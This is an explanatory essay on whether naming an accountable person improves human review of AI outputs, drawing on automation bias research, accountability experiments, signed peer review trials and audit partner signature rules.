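# Does naming a responsible person make people check AI outputs more carefully?

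## What named accountability and careful review mean

Named accountability means recording an identifiable individual as answerable for a decision, an output or a system. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often adopt it to guard against the AI's mistakes. For example, a recruiter might have 100 applications to review. Software reads them, ranks the applicants and recommends whether to interview each one. Nothing goes out until the recruiter gives her sign-off, a recorded approval by an identified person that lets an output take effect. The record then shows her name beside every recommendation, and she can open the original CVs with one click.

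If she is named as the person responsible, she might open more CVs and find the software's mistakes, or she might approve as fast as she would have done anonymously. She might also turn down more recommendations, including sound ones, because a cautious record looks better if someone asks about it. Being named could also affect the scope she gives the software, meaning the range of actions, data and cases it may handle without her approval, such as declining the bottom fifty applicants.

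The argument for holding a person responsible for decisions is older than current AI. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. This argument is about who can be held accountable for a decision, and it doesn't show whether that person will check the computer's output.

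### Responsibility, accountability, liability and identifiability

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, whether or not anyone later asks for an account of it. The recruiter is responsible for screening applicants even if her manager never looks at a single decision. Philosophers use the word more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person had some control over the outcome, could consider the likely consequences, and was free to act otherwise. An older edition of the entry starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's four senses of responsibility, which concern a person's role, what they caused, their liability and their capacities. The recruiter's duty to screen belongs to her role. If she cannot find out how the software reached its ranking,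 or has no power to change it, she may not meet those three conditions for moral responsibility, even though her name stays in the record.

Accountability is the expectation that a person may have to explain and justify their conduct to someone else who can judge it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article on public administration, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences is essential. Bovens thinks it is, because it separates being held to account from merely supplying information.

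People give accounts of this kind after a decision, so an account can improve the decision only if the person thinks about it beforehand. Bovens notes that many actors do anticipate a bad verdict and adjust. Psychologists make that anticipation part of the definition. *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, by Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, defines accountability as the expectation of having to explain, justify and defend one's judgements to an audience. This definition is more useful for the recruiter's case, because a manager's plan to question her next month won't affect how she works today unless she expects the questions.

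What she expects to be judged on also matters. Process accountability means the forum judges how she reached a decision, such as whether she read the CV, while outcome accountability means it judges only the result, such as whether the new employee lasted a year.

Liability is exposure to legal consequences such as damages or a penalty, and it does not have to fall on the person named in the record. Bovens points out that most Western countries allow an organisation to be held liable as a whole, so a court does not have to establish which individual did what. The recruiter may have to explain herself to her manager while the company pays the rejected applicant.

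Identifiability, the least demanding of these ideas, means that others can trace what a person did to that person. Bovens denies that transparency alone amounts to accountability, since it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. By the same reasoning, putting a name in a file that nobody opens does not amount to accountability either.

"A name on it" can therefore mean different things. The weakest form is a log entry. In an example from outside hiring, the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the EU AI Act's requirement that logs of high-risk remote biometric identification systems identify the people who verified the results. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 12*, a separate online edition of the law, gives 2 December 2027 as the date this starts to apply to those systems. A signature requires more of the recruiter because she has to act herself,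 perhaps by signing under a sentence stating that she has read the applications. If the letters to applicants carry her name, strangers can complain about her. A legal duty of human oversight may go further and specify what she must do and what follows if she does not. One arrangement can combine several of these.

Researchers also often combine naming with the expectation of judgement, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. In the first experiment by Sedikides and colleagues, students graded their own essays. One group wrote their first names on each page and expected to defend the grades to a graduate student in a ten-minute conversation. The other group used a five-digit number they chose themselves and were told that nobody could trace the grades to them. A difference between these groups could come from the name, the expected conversation or both. Much of the research on accountability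 similarly tests the expectation of judgement, with naming as one part of it.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Named accountability is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. This bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a recruiter doesn't check an applicant's impossible employment dates because the software raised no alarm. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that other available information contradicts, as when a recruiter follows the software's advice to decline an applicant for lack of a licence, even though the licence is on page two of the CV.

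A laboratory study for NASA measured both. The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft's symbol passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials, each lasting just over eight minutes.

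Half the students worked from the map and gauges alone. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the other instruments were always right.

The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which covered the version published in 1999, reports these results as 41% and 3%. Both groups faced the same six events on the same instruments, so the comparison is good evidence that having the aid caused the misses. Skitka counted a miss only when a student did nothing, so a student who pressed the wrong button still counted as having noticed the event.

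On six other events the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of the six on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. People without an aid have no directives to follow, so these figures have no comparison group. They show how common commission errors were in this setting but do not measure an increase over unaided work.

Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the monitoring made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This is a weak sign of diffusion of responsibility, the drop in felt responsibility and effort when people share a task with others or with a machine. The students filled in the questionnaire after the task, so they may have been explaining their own performance to themselves. Too much trust in the aid is not an obvious explanation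 for the errors, because students followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy. It gave correct notice of 94% of events, and the students who used it later put the figure at about 81%.

A name in the record is presumably meant to counteract this feeling. But Skitka's study didn't test the effect of a name, or of accountability more generally, because the accountability conditions were the same for all the students with the aid. Other experiments made operators answer for their performance.

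Automation bias also occurs outside the flight task with students. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training or instructions do not prevent it. The bias does not seem to require divided attention either. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in single tasks such as reading medical images. However, these sources do not justify applying the 41% from the flight task to recruitment.

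Jovchevski and colleagues also separate two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The flight study recorded which buttons the students pressed, which doesn't show whether they had looked at the gauge first. Naming a responsible person would help against the weak form, because a recruiter who expects questions has a reason to open the CV. If she has already read it and assumes the software is more reliable than she is, it is less clear what her name adds, and deferring to the software may even feel easier to defend.

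Both forms of automation bias require that contrary evidence was available. If the recruiter approves a bad recommendation because she sees only a score, or has four seconds for each applicant, the fault is in how the company arranged the work. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call her approval automation bias.

### Measuring careful review

People can also trust AI too little. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a system make mistakes discount its advice even where the system outperforms human judgement. A recruiter who rejects every second recommendation is not necessarily careful. Any useful definition of careful review has to account for excessive distrust, and four measures together do so.

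Careful review can be measured in four ways. The first is effort, meaning the time the reviewer spends and the pages she opens. Pages are the better indicator, because verification means checking an output against other evidence, and she can spend a long time rereading the software's own summary. The second and third are the number of errors she catches and the number of correct outputs she wrongly rejects. A count of overrides (her decisions to reject or change the system's recommendations) cannot replace these two measures because it combines caught errors with wrong rejections. The fourth is final accuracy, the share of decisions that are right after her review.

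Suppose six of the software's 100 recommendations are wrong. Each recommendation is either to invite or to decline, so overriding a wrong one corrects it and overriding a correct one creates a mistake. Final accuracy is then 94, plus the number of errors caught, minus the number of correct recommendations rejected. Three imaginary recruiters might score as follows.

| Recruiter | CVs opened | Errors caught (of 6) | Good outputs rejected (of 94) | Final accuracy |
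|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| Checks and overrides freely | 100 | 4 | 5 | 93% |
| Checks and overrides only on clear evidence | 100 | 4 | 1 | 97% |

The recruiter who opened nothing ends up more accurate than the one who opened every CV and caught two thirds of the errors. The second recruiter wrongly rejected only about 5% of the good recommendations, but there were so few errors to find that these rejections outnumbered the errors she caught. If the software were worse, with 20 wrong recommendations in 100, and she caught and wrongly rejected at the same rates, she would catch about 13 errors and reject about four good recommendations. That would raise accuracy from 80% to about 89%. She is equally careful in both cases, but final accuracy depends heavily on how often the software is wrong, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well anyone checked.

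Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. If letting one of the software's errors through does ten times as much harm as overriding a good recommendation, the recruiter who approves everything causes 60 units of harm and the one who overrides freely causes 25, even though she is less accurate.

The flight study shows the same divergence in real data. Students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without it (88.67 against 83.68), even though they missed far more of the six events on which the aid was silent. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. The two groups reported equal effort. Whether the aid looks like a success therefore depends on whether it is judged by overall accuracy or by the six silent events alone.

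An experimenter can plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. The recruiter's employer does not know which six recommendations are wrong, and is likely to count what the system already logs, such as minutes, clicks and overrides. All of these could rise after the employer attaches her name to the decisions, even if she catches no more errors than before. Claims that a named reviewer "checks more carefully" therefore need separate figures for effort, errors caught, good outputs rejected and final accuracy.

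## How expecting to answer for a decision changes thinking

Laboratory research on accountability rarely provides all four of those figures. Psychologists have mostly recorded how people reason, and what they conclude, when they expect to explain themselves. Their experiments still help with the recruiter's case because they show that this expectation can make thinking either more careful or more defensive, but few isolate the effect of being traceable.

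### The parts of accountability

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock published an influential review of this research in 1999. Sedikides and colleagues took from it the idea that accountability has several components, which experimenters can try to separate. Four components matter for a named reviewer: being identifiable, expecting to be evaluated, having to give reasons and facing consequences.

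When the recruiter is identifiable, she expects that others can connect a decision to her, so she is less able to slack off unnoticed. Sedikides and colleagues cite earlier studies in which identifiable group members put in more effort and were less greedy than unidentifiable ones. If the recruiter also expects an evaluation, she expects someone to compare her work with a standard, which gives her a reason to find weak points in her work before the evaluator does.

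When she expects to give reasons, she anticipates a question such as "Why did you decline this applicant?" If she is still undecided, she may read the CV so that she has an answer. If she has already decided, she may only look for arguments for her decision. Consequences add a reward or a penalty. In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation from Erasmus University Rotterdam, Sluga counts damage to reputation as a consequence because it can lead to tangible losses later. She may respond to the prospect of consequences by working harder, or by choosing whichever decision would be easiest to defend.

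These parts do not always occur together. Sluga notes that some experimenters judge people only on results and never ask for an explanation. An employer could likewise cut the recruiter's bonus after a bad hire without asking how she read the CV.

### Tracing the effect to identifiability and judgement

Sedikides and colleagues ran four experiments to find out which part of accountability changes how people grade their own work. In each, undergraduates wrote a one-page opinion essay about space exploration and graded it on five dimensions, such as clarity and logic. The first experiment, the comparison of named and anonymous students described earlier, had 77 participants. On a nine-point scale, the accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.31 and the others 6.82, a small difference at the edge of statistical significance.

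The accountable students might have graded themselves lower because they had a specific reader in mind, since the anonymous students' grades were going to unnamed researchers elsewhere. So in the next experiment, all 82 students were told that their grades would go to the same person, Chris Becker. Half of each group believed Chris was a star doctoral student, and half believed Chris was still at high school. Accountable students again graded themselves lower, at 7.71 against 9.43 for anonymous students on an eleven-point scale. Students also graded themselves lower when they believed Chris was a doctoral student, but accountability made a similar difference in both cases.

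To isolate the effect of being identifiable, the researchers then divided 150 students into three groups. The first expected to defend their grades to Chris under their own names, and gave themselves 7.21. The second expected to write an anonymous justification for Chris to scrutinise, and gave themselves 7.94. The third, who were not accountable, gave themselves 8.27, which did not differ reliably from the anonymous group's grade. Having to give reasons therefore had little detectable effect on anonymous students.

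However, the study did not fully separate being named from expecting to give reasons, because removing the name also weakened that expectation. Of the students who answered a question about this, 40 of 45 in the named group believed they would have to justify their grades, compared with 28 of 49 in the anonymous group. Sedikides and colleagues adjusted for this belief statistically and still found a difference between the groups, which supports their interpretation but does not prove it.

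Their last experiment, with 115 students, varied how judgemental Chris was. Some students learned that Chris would evaluate every sentence and record an impression in a notebook. Others learned that Chris was relaxed and would avoid forming any impression. Accountable students who expected the harsh reader gave themselves an average of 6.37, and those who expected the relaxed reader gave themselves 7.78. That second average is almost the same as the one for unaccountable students (7.79), even though the accountable students were identifiable and expected to explain their grades. Expecting a harsh reader did not lower the grades that unaccountable students gave themselves.

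Sedikides and colleagues conclude that identifiability works by making people expect evaluation and therefore dwell on their weaknesses. The grades fit that explanation, but the direct check of it failed because the harsh-reader and relaxed-reader groups reported expecting similar levels of evaluation (4.39 and 4.03 out of 7). Students with the harsh reader reported thinking more about their weaknesses as writers, but they answered that question after grading, so giving a low grade could have prompted the thoughts.

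These results are weak evidence about how people check someone else's work. The students had no errors to find and no documents to open. They were restraining a tendency to flatter themselves, and the recruiter has no such stake in the software's ranking unless she chose the software or set it up. The experiments also compared the students' grades only with one another, so the lower grades may have been more accurate or just more modest. A similar shift in a reviewer could lead to more overrides, whether or not they were correct.

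The way the parts depend on each other seems more likely to carry over. Being traceable made a difference when the students also expected a critical reader, even though Chris had no power over them. This suggests that formal penalties are not necessary for some effect.

### When accountability improves thinking

According to Sluga, later researchers who wanted to reduce bias settled on telling people, before they see the evidence, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they do not know. The successful versions also tend to ask people to explain how they reached their judgement.

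Tetlock's explanation for these conditions starts from the idea that people want approval and want to avoid unnecessary mental work. If the recruiter knows that her manager likes the software, agreeing with it wins approval with little effort. If she has already approved its recommendation, changing her mind would make her look weak, so she puts her effort into defending the approval. If she doesn't know what her manager prefers and hasn't yet committed to a decision, she has to work out what objections someone might raise, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism".

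Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these predictions on 325 participants. They gave their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay completely confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded discussion. Some of this second group knew that the other person was liberal, some knew that the person was conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards.

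Two coders rated the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. One who weighed disgust at some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. To score higher, a participant had to connect such considerations to each other. The researchers measured attitudes on a separate seven-point scale, with higher numbers being more liberal.

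| Expected audience | Complexity when thinking before taking a position | Complexity when thinking after taking a position | Attitude when thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who thought first and faced an unknown audience reasoned in the most complex way. The improvement was about half a point, and their average score of 2.05 still reflects little more than a one-sided view with a qualification added. They signed their names only after recording their thoughts and positions, so signing cannot explain the difference. The conversation they expected is a better explanation, although it would also have made them identifiable.

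Participants who knew the audience's views moved towards them, but only if they wrote down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be almost automatic, but these participants seem to have reasoned their way towards the audience's position. A reviewer who agrees with her manager may therefore have thought about the case and still have been influenced by what the manager wants.

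People who expected to defend a position they had already stated thought in simpler terms and produced more one-sided thoughts. Commitment alone did not simplify thinking, since participants with no audience showed about the same complexity before and after taking a position. If the recruiter looks at the software's score, makes up her mind and only then considers what she would tell her manager, expecting to be questioned could make her more committed to a mistaken decision.

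All the accountable participants in that experiment knew about the discussion before they took a position. An earlier experiment by Tetlock used evidence from a legal case to test whether it matters when people learn they will be accountable. People usually give too much weight to whatever they read first. Sluga reports that accountability reduced this bias only when people learned about it before they began evaluating the evidence. This suggests that telling the recruiter on Monday that an auditor will question her on Friday has a different effect from telling her on Friday, when she has already made her decisions.

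Serious consequences can strengthen the defensive response. In a business simulation by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision-makers persisted most in putting resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board.

There is also some evidence that accountability under good conditions improves the accuracy of people's judgements as well as the complexity of their reasoning. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987), participants saw some of a real person's answers to a personality test and predicted others. Those who expected to justify their views made more accurate predictions and had more realistic confidence in them. This task is closer to the recruiter's job than grading one's own essay is, because participants were judging someone else and their predictions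 could turn out wrong. But they made their judgements from scratch, while the recruiter starts with a recommendation.

### More thought, worse judgement

Even in these favourable conditions, thinking harder does not always help. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict, among other things, the grades of a student, Robert. They learned that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also learned facts that earlier raters had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. The researchers told everyone to predict the university average of 3.0 if they had no useful information.

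The irrelevant facts pulled predictions towards the average. Among students who expected no questions, predictions were 0.58 grade points away from 3.0 when they saw only the study hours, and 0.32 away when they also saw the irrelevant facts. Among students who expected an interview about their reasoning, the distance was 0.62 without the irrelevant facts and 0.11 with them, so the irrelevant facts had almost stopped them from using the study hours. A second task, about a therapy patient, produced the same pattern.

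The accountable students in Tetlock and Boettger's study seem to have used more of everything they read, whether or not it was useful. One of them decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality and counted it against him. Expecting questions does not seem to have made them avoid extreme answers. When students received additional relevant evidence, for example that Robert studied little and also found his courses boring, the accountable ones made more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 against 0.67 points from the average).

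A recruiter who expects to discuss an application might similarly read the whole CV, notice that the applicant runs marathons, and let this soften her view of a missing licence. The extra reading could make her decision worse, but it would help her more if she knew which evidence was relevant.

### Audiences with a preference

Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about what their audience wants. *Do the Right Thing* examined this in a simulated meeting about an advertisement with account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the groups they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most objectively accurate information. Although the meeting was simulated, the participants were professionals making a familiar kind of decision, so this is useful evidence that the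 conformity in Tetlock's experiments is not limited to political opinions.

Sluga gives performance reviews as another example. Managers who have to justify their ratings to the employees they rate tend to inflate them. He doubts that an organisation could keep employees' preferences secret here, and suggests adding a second audience with different preferences, such as a committee that compares ratings across managers. The recruiter may similarly answer to a hiring manager who wants vacancies filled quickly. If only that manager questions her, having her name on the decision gives her a reason to be fast. She would also have a reason to avoid wrongly rejecting applicants if someone who cares about those mistakes questioned her too.

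### Judging the process or the outcome

Most studies that compare process and outcome accountability have favoured process accountability, according to Sluga's review. In an early example, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge other people's attitudes. Participants' probability estimates were more accurate when they had to account for how they reached them than when they had to account for the results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because both add pressure without any guidance on how to succeed.

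Researchers do not agree on why process accountability does better. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that it provides guidance, but Sluga finds this implausible, since experimenters usually tell people only that they must explain their method. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also suggested that being judged on results people cannot fully control causes stress, which harms performance. The only study Sluga knows of that measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

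The best-supported explanation is that people judged on process consider more information or think about it more deliberately. This explanation matters most for the recruiter because it implies that she would open more CVs. But the evidence on searching is mixed. An eye-tracking study by Dalla Via and colleagues found that people put more effort into searching when they were judged on process. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates recorded which information people looked at and found no difference.

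Outcome accountability did better in a much larger experiment. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to process, outcome or mixed accountability, or to none. Over ten months the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether a European Union country would report a case of Ebola by a given date, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed. The process group had to follow forecasting guidelines, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. The outcome group received the same guidelines, but the researchers judged them on whether they got the answers right.

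Accountable forecasters were more accurate than those with no accountability. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters under process accountability shared knowledge more effectively, which improved the accuracy of others who read what they wrote. Mixed accountability produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

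Chang and colleagues argue that earlier experiments favoured process accountability partly because of their design. Most took place in a single session, with stable tasks and known best methods, so participants had little chance to learn from results. In a changing environment, people judged on results are free to drop a method that is not working, while people judged on process have a reason to keep using it, because they can say afterwards that they followed the guidelines. The researchers also warn that any such comparison depends on the versions tested, since a study can always compare a good form of one with a poor form of the other.

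Every question in the tournament eventually had a public answer, which is often not true in recruitment. The recruiter's employer may learn within a year that someone she invited and hired was unsuitable, but it will rarely learn that an applicant she declined would have been excellent. If the employer judged her only on the outcomes it could see, she could protect herself by declining any applicant she had doubts about. Judging her process avoids this problem, because an auditor doesn't need to know how the applicant would have performed to check whether she compared the recommendation with the CV.

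However, the benefit of process accountability depends on the process. Sluga notes that outcome accountability produced better performance when experimenters tied process accountability to a standard that did not suit the task. If the recruiter's employer requires her to complete a checklist that leaves out the CV, she can satisfy the auditor without catching any errors.

### Replication problems

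The preference for process accountability over outcome accountability rests on research that, according to Sluga, has almost no independent replications. One of the field's early findings has since failed an independent replication.

"Escalation of commitment" means continuing to invest in a failing course of action. Simonson and Staw (1992) reasoned that people who feel responsible for earlier losses may invest more in the hope of being proved right, and that they are reluctant to expose their errors to others. In their experiment, people judged on their decision process put less additional money into the failing course than people judged on results. They proposed judging people this way, called process accountability, to get them to stop investing in failing courses of action.

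Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate Simonson and Staw's study in 2021. They kept their materials and procedure as close as possible to the original but did not find its effects, and FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records the attempt as a failure. The researchers then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability than the original. FORRT lists no other replication of the study.

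This gives us less reason to expect process accountability to help a reviewer reverse her own earlier approvals, the situation closest to the one Simonson and Staw studied. It is less relevant to whether accountability helps someone who has not yet decided. Tetlock's results on that question have somewhat broader support because other investigators reported similar reductions in bias, but much of the work came from his own group and used small samples of students.

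Related work on responsibility has fared a little better. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's 1976 experiment on personal responsibility and escalation. That experiment concerned responsibility for an earlier decision, which people can feel without expecting to answer to anyone. If the effect is real, a recruiter who feels responsible for an approval may find it harder to withdraw, even if nobody will ask her about it.

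## What a signature changes: peer review, audits and court filings

Scientific journals, accounting regulators and courts all have rules about whose name goes on a piece of work, and some have changed those rules while the work stayed much the same. The changes affected professionals checking real documents, so their experience is more relevant to the recruiter than students' essay grades. In most of these settings, however, someone already knew who had done the work, and the new rule mainly changed who else could find out.

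### Signed peer review

When researchers submit a paper to a scientific journal, an editor usually sends it to outside experts, who look for flaws and recommend whether to publish it. Traditionally, the editor knows who these reviewers are but the authors do not. Signing a review also identifies the reviewer to the authors, who would like the review to be favourable.

The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, has tested signing in randomised trials. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and chose at random which one would be named to the authors. Editors who did not know which reviewer would be named then rated the reports on a five-point scale. Reports by identified reviewers averaged 3.09 and those by anonymous reviewers 3.06, a difference that could easily be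 chance. The two groups also took about the same time and made similar recommendations. But 35% of those asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous.

A 2000 trial by Walsh and colleagues at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* was more encouraging, and *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open practices, lists it among the studies that found a benefit. Of the 322 reviewers invited, 245 agreed to take part. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned 408 reviews to be signed or unsigned. Signed reviews scored 3.35 out of 5 for quality and unsigned ones 3.14. The difference was statistically reliable, but only about half the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to an editor.

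Signed reviews were also slightly more courteous (4.51 against 4.27 out of 5), although most reviews in both groups were polite. Reviewers who signed reported spending 2.05 hours on the review, against 1.65 hours for those who did not, but barely half of the assigned reviews included this information. The largest difference was in how often reviewers recommended rejection, which was 18% of the time in signed reviews and 33% in unsigned ones. Nobody knew which papers deserved rejection, so the trial cannot show whether reviewers who signed were fairer or just less willing to offend an author who would learn their name.

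Both trials judged a reviewer's report by features such as whether it discussed the paper's methods and supported its comments with examples. A report can do both and still miss a serious mistake. *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) instead counted the errors that reviewers caught. The researchers took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, some of whom had to sign. The 221 who replied commented on about two of the eight weaknesses on average, and signing made no detectable difference. This is the most useful of the peer review results for the recruiter's case, because the researchers knew which weaknesses the reviewers should have found.

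The *BMJ* later went further and made the reviewer's name public. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, analysed reviews of 471 papers. By this time the journal routinely showed signed reviews to authors, so every reviewer in the trial signed. For roughly half of the papers, the journal also told reviewers, after they agreed to review but before they started, that their report might appear on its website.

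Editors rated the two groups almost equally, at 3.40 and 3.36, and the authors' ratings did not differ reliably either. The trial was large enough to rule out an improvement of 0.4. Reviewers who expected publication took 182 minutes on average, 25 minutes longer than the others. They may have spent the extra time polishing their sentences, checking the paper or both.

| Trial | Who could learn the name | Quality with more exposure | Quality with less exposure | Extra time |
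|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1999 | Authors, or only the journal | 3.09 | 3.06 | No reliable difference |
| *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | Authors, or only the journal | 3.35 | 3.14 | 24 minutes |
| *BMJ*, 2010 | Public and authors, or authors only | 3.40 | 3.36 | 25 minutes |

Reviewers in the 2010 trial were already named, and the trial tested the effect of showing their names to a wider audience, so it should not count as a test of signing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals*, a review of seven randomised trials of open reviewing, left one trial out of its combined estimate for this reason. Of the other six, some revealed the reviewer's identity only to fellow reviewers and others revealed it to the authors.

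Refusals complicate all of this evidence. In the 2010 trial, 568 of the 1,039 people the *BMJ* approached declined. That figure doesn't show how many were deterred by the prospect of publication, because the journal had no ordinary refusal rate from the same period for comparison, and 45% of the first-choice reviewers who declined papers that stayed in the study said they were too busy. Nobody withdrew after learning that their review might go online. But van Rooyen and colleagues point out that people who accept the possibility of publication may be more careful reviewers to begin with, in which case the trial tested the extra exposure on people who had less need of it.

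In the psychiatry trial, the reviewers who refused to sign wrote worse reviews, with an average score of 2.78, below both randomised groups. If a journal made signing compulsory, its average review quality could therefore rise because weaker reviewers had left, even if no individual reviewer improved. It would also have fewer reviewers. The same problem affects studies of journals where signing is optional. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes one by Thelwall in which signed reviews were 15% longer, but people who choose to sign may already write longer reviews.

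Reviewers seem more comfortable having their reviews published when they can stay anonymous. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019) examined 18,525 reviews from before and during an Elsevier pilot that published reviewers' reports (*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals*). Publishing the reports did not significantly reduce reviewers' willingness to take part, but only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to have their names published with them.

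If these results carry over to recruitment, putting the recruiter's name on letters to applicants would make her spend somewhat longer on each letter without catching many more errors. She might also become more lenient, since applicants would be the ones to complain. The trials are less useful for deciding whether her employer should record her name internally, because the journal already knew who every reviewer was. A reviewer whom even the editor couldn't identify might have done much worse.

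### Naming the audit partner

Audits give more direct evidence about how carefully professionals check for mistakes, although nobody has randomised them. An audit firm examines a company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. One senior member of the firm, the engagement partner, leads the work. For a long time, readers of the accounts in Britain and the United States saw only the firm's name.

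The UK has required audit partners to sign the audit report personally for financial years starting on or after 6 April 2008. The United States introduced a weaker measure in 2017. Under Rule 3211 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies, the firm names the partner in a separate public document called Form AP, but the partner does not have to sign anything new.

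Supporters of the American rule argued that publishing partners' names would make them more accountable and let investors judge their records, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). Opponents replied that partners already faced internal quality controls and outside inspection, so publishing the name would add nothing. Even before the rule, colleagues, the client and the regulator could find out who had led an audit.

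Researchers cannot see which mistakes an auditor caught before the accounts came out, so they look for signs in the published accounts and audit reports. One sign is "abnormal accruals", accounting adjustments to profit that a company's ordinary business does not explain, which can mean that managers have made the results look better than they were. Researchers also look at how many companies just reach an earnings target and how often auditors issue a qualified report, which states a reservation about the accounts.

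Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts before and after the signature rule. Abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies met an earnings threshold, qualified reports became more common and audit fees rose. An extract from their paper in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* suggests one explanation, that greater accountability leads partners and their teams to do more work. The higher fees fit that explanation, but partners might also have charged more because they felt more exposed.

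The rule took effect in the year of the financial crisis, which makes the comparison difficult. Auditors have good reason to be cautious about struggling companies and are more likely to qualify their reports on them, whether or not they sign personally. If a study compared only the years before and after the rule, the effects of the crisis would look like effects of the signature.

Carcello and Li tried to deal with this by also following similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe over the same years. Suppose an index of audit quality rises by five points in Britain and by four in countries without a new rule. Signing could then explain at most one point of the British rise. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. The crisis did not affect all countries and their regulators equally,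 so there is still some doubt about the British result.

By contrast, a 2014 study by Blay and colleagues detected no substantial change on several measures of audit quality after the Netherlands began requiring audit partners to sign, which they had not traditionally done. The study compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and also with British audits, because Britain did not introduce the requirement at the same time. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* cites the study among the mixed findings from other countries.

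The American studies also reach different conclusions, perhaps partly because they use different comparisons. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees both rose significantly in the first year of Rule 3211, and that audits finished sooner. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used several comparison groups to estimate how much of any change the rule had caused. One group was companies that published their reports before the requirement began on 31 January, and so did not have to file Form AP. These companies, which Virginia Tech's *Sarah Stein's Research Casts Doubt on Value of PCAOB Regulation Regarding Audit Partner Disclosure* calls "pseudo adopters", had the same regulator and economy over the same period, so they are a better comparison than companies abroad.

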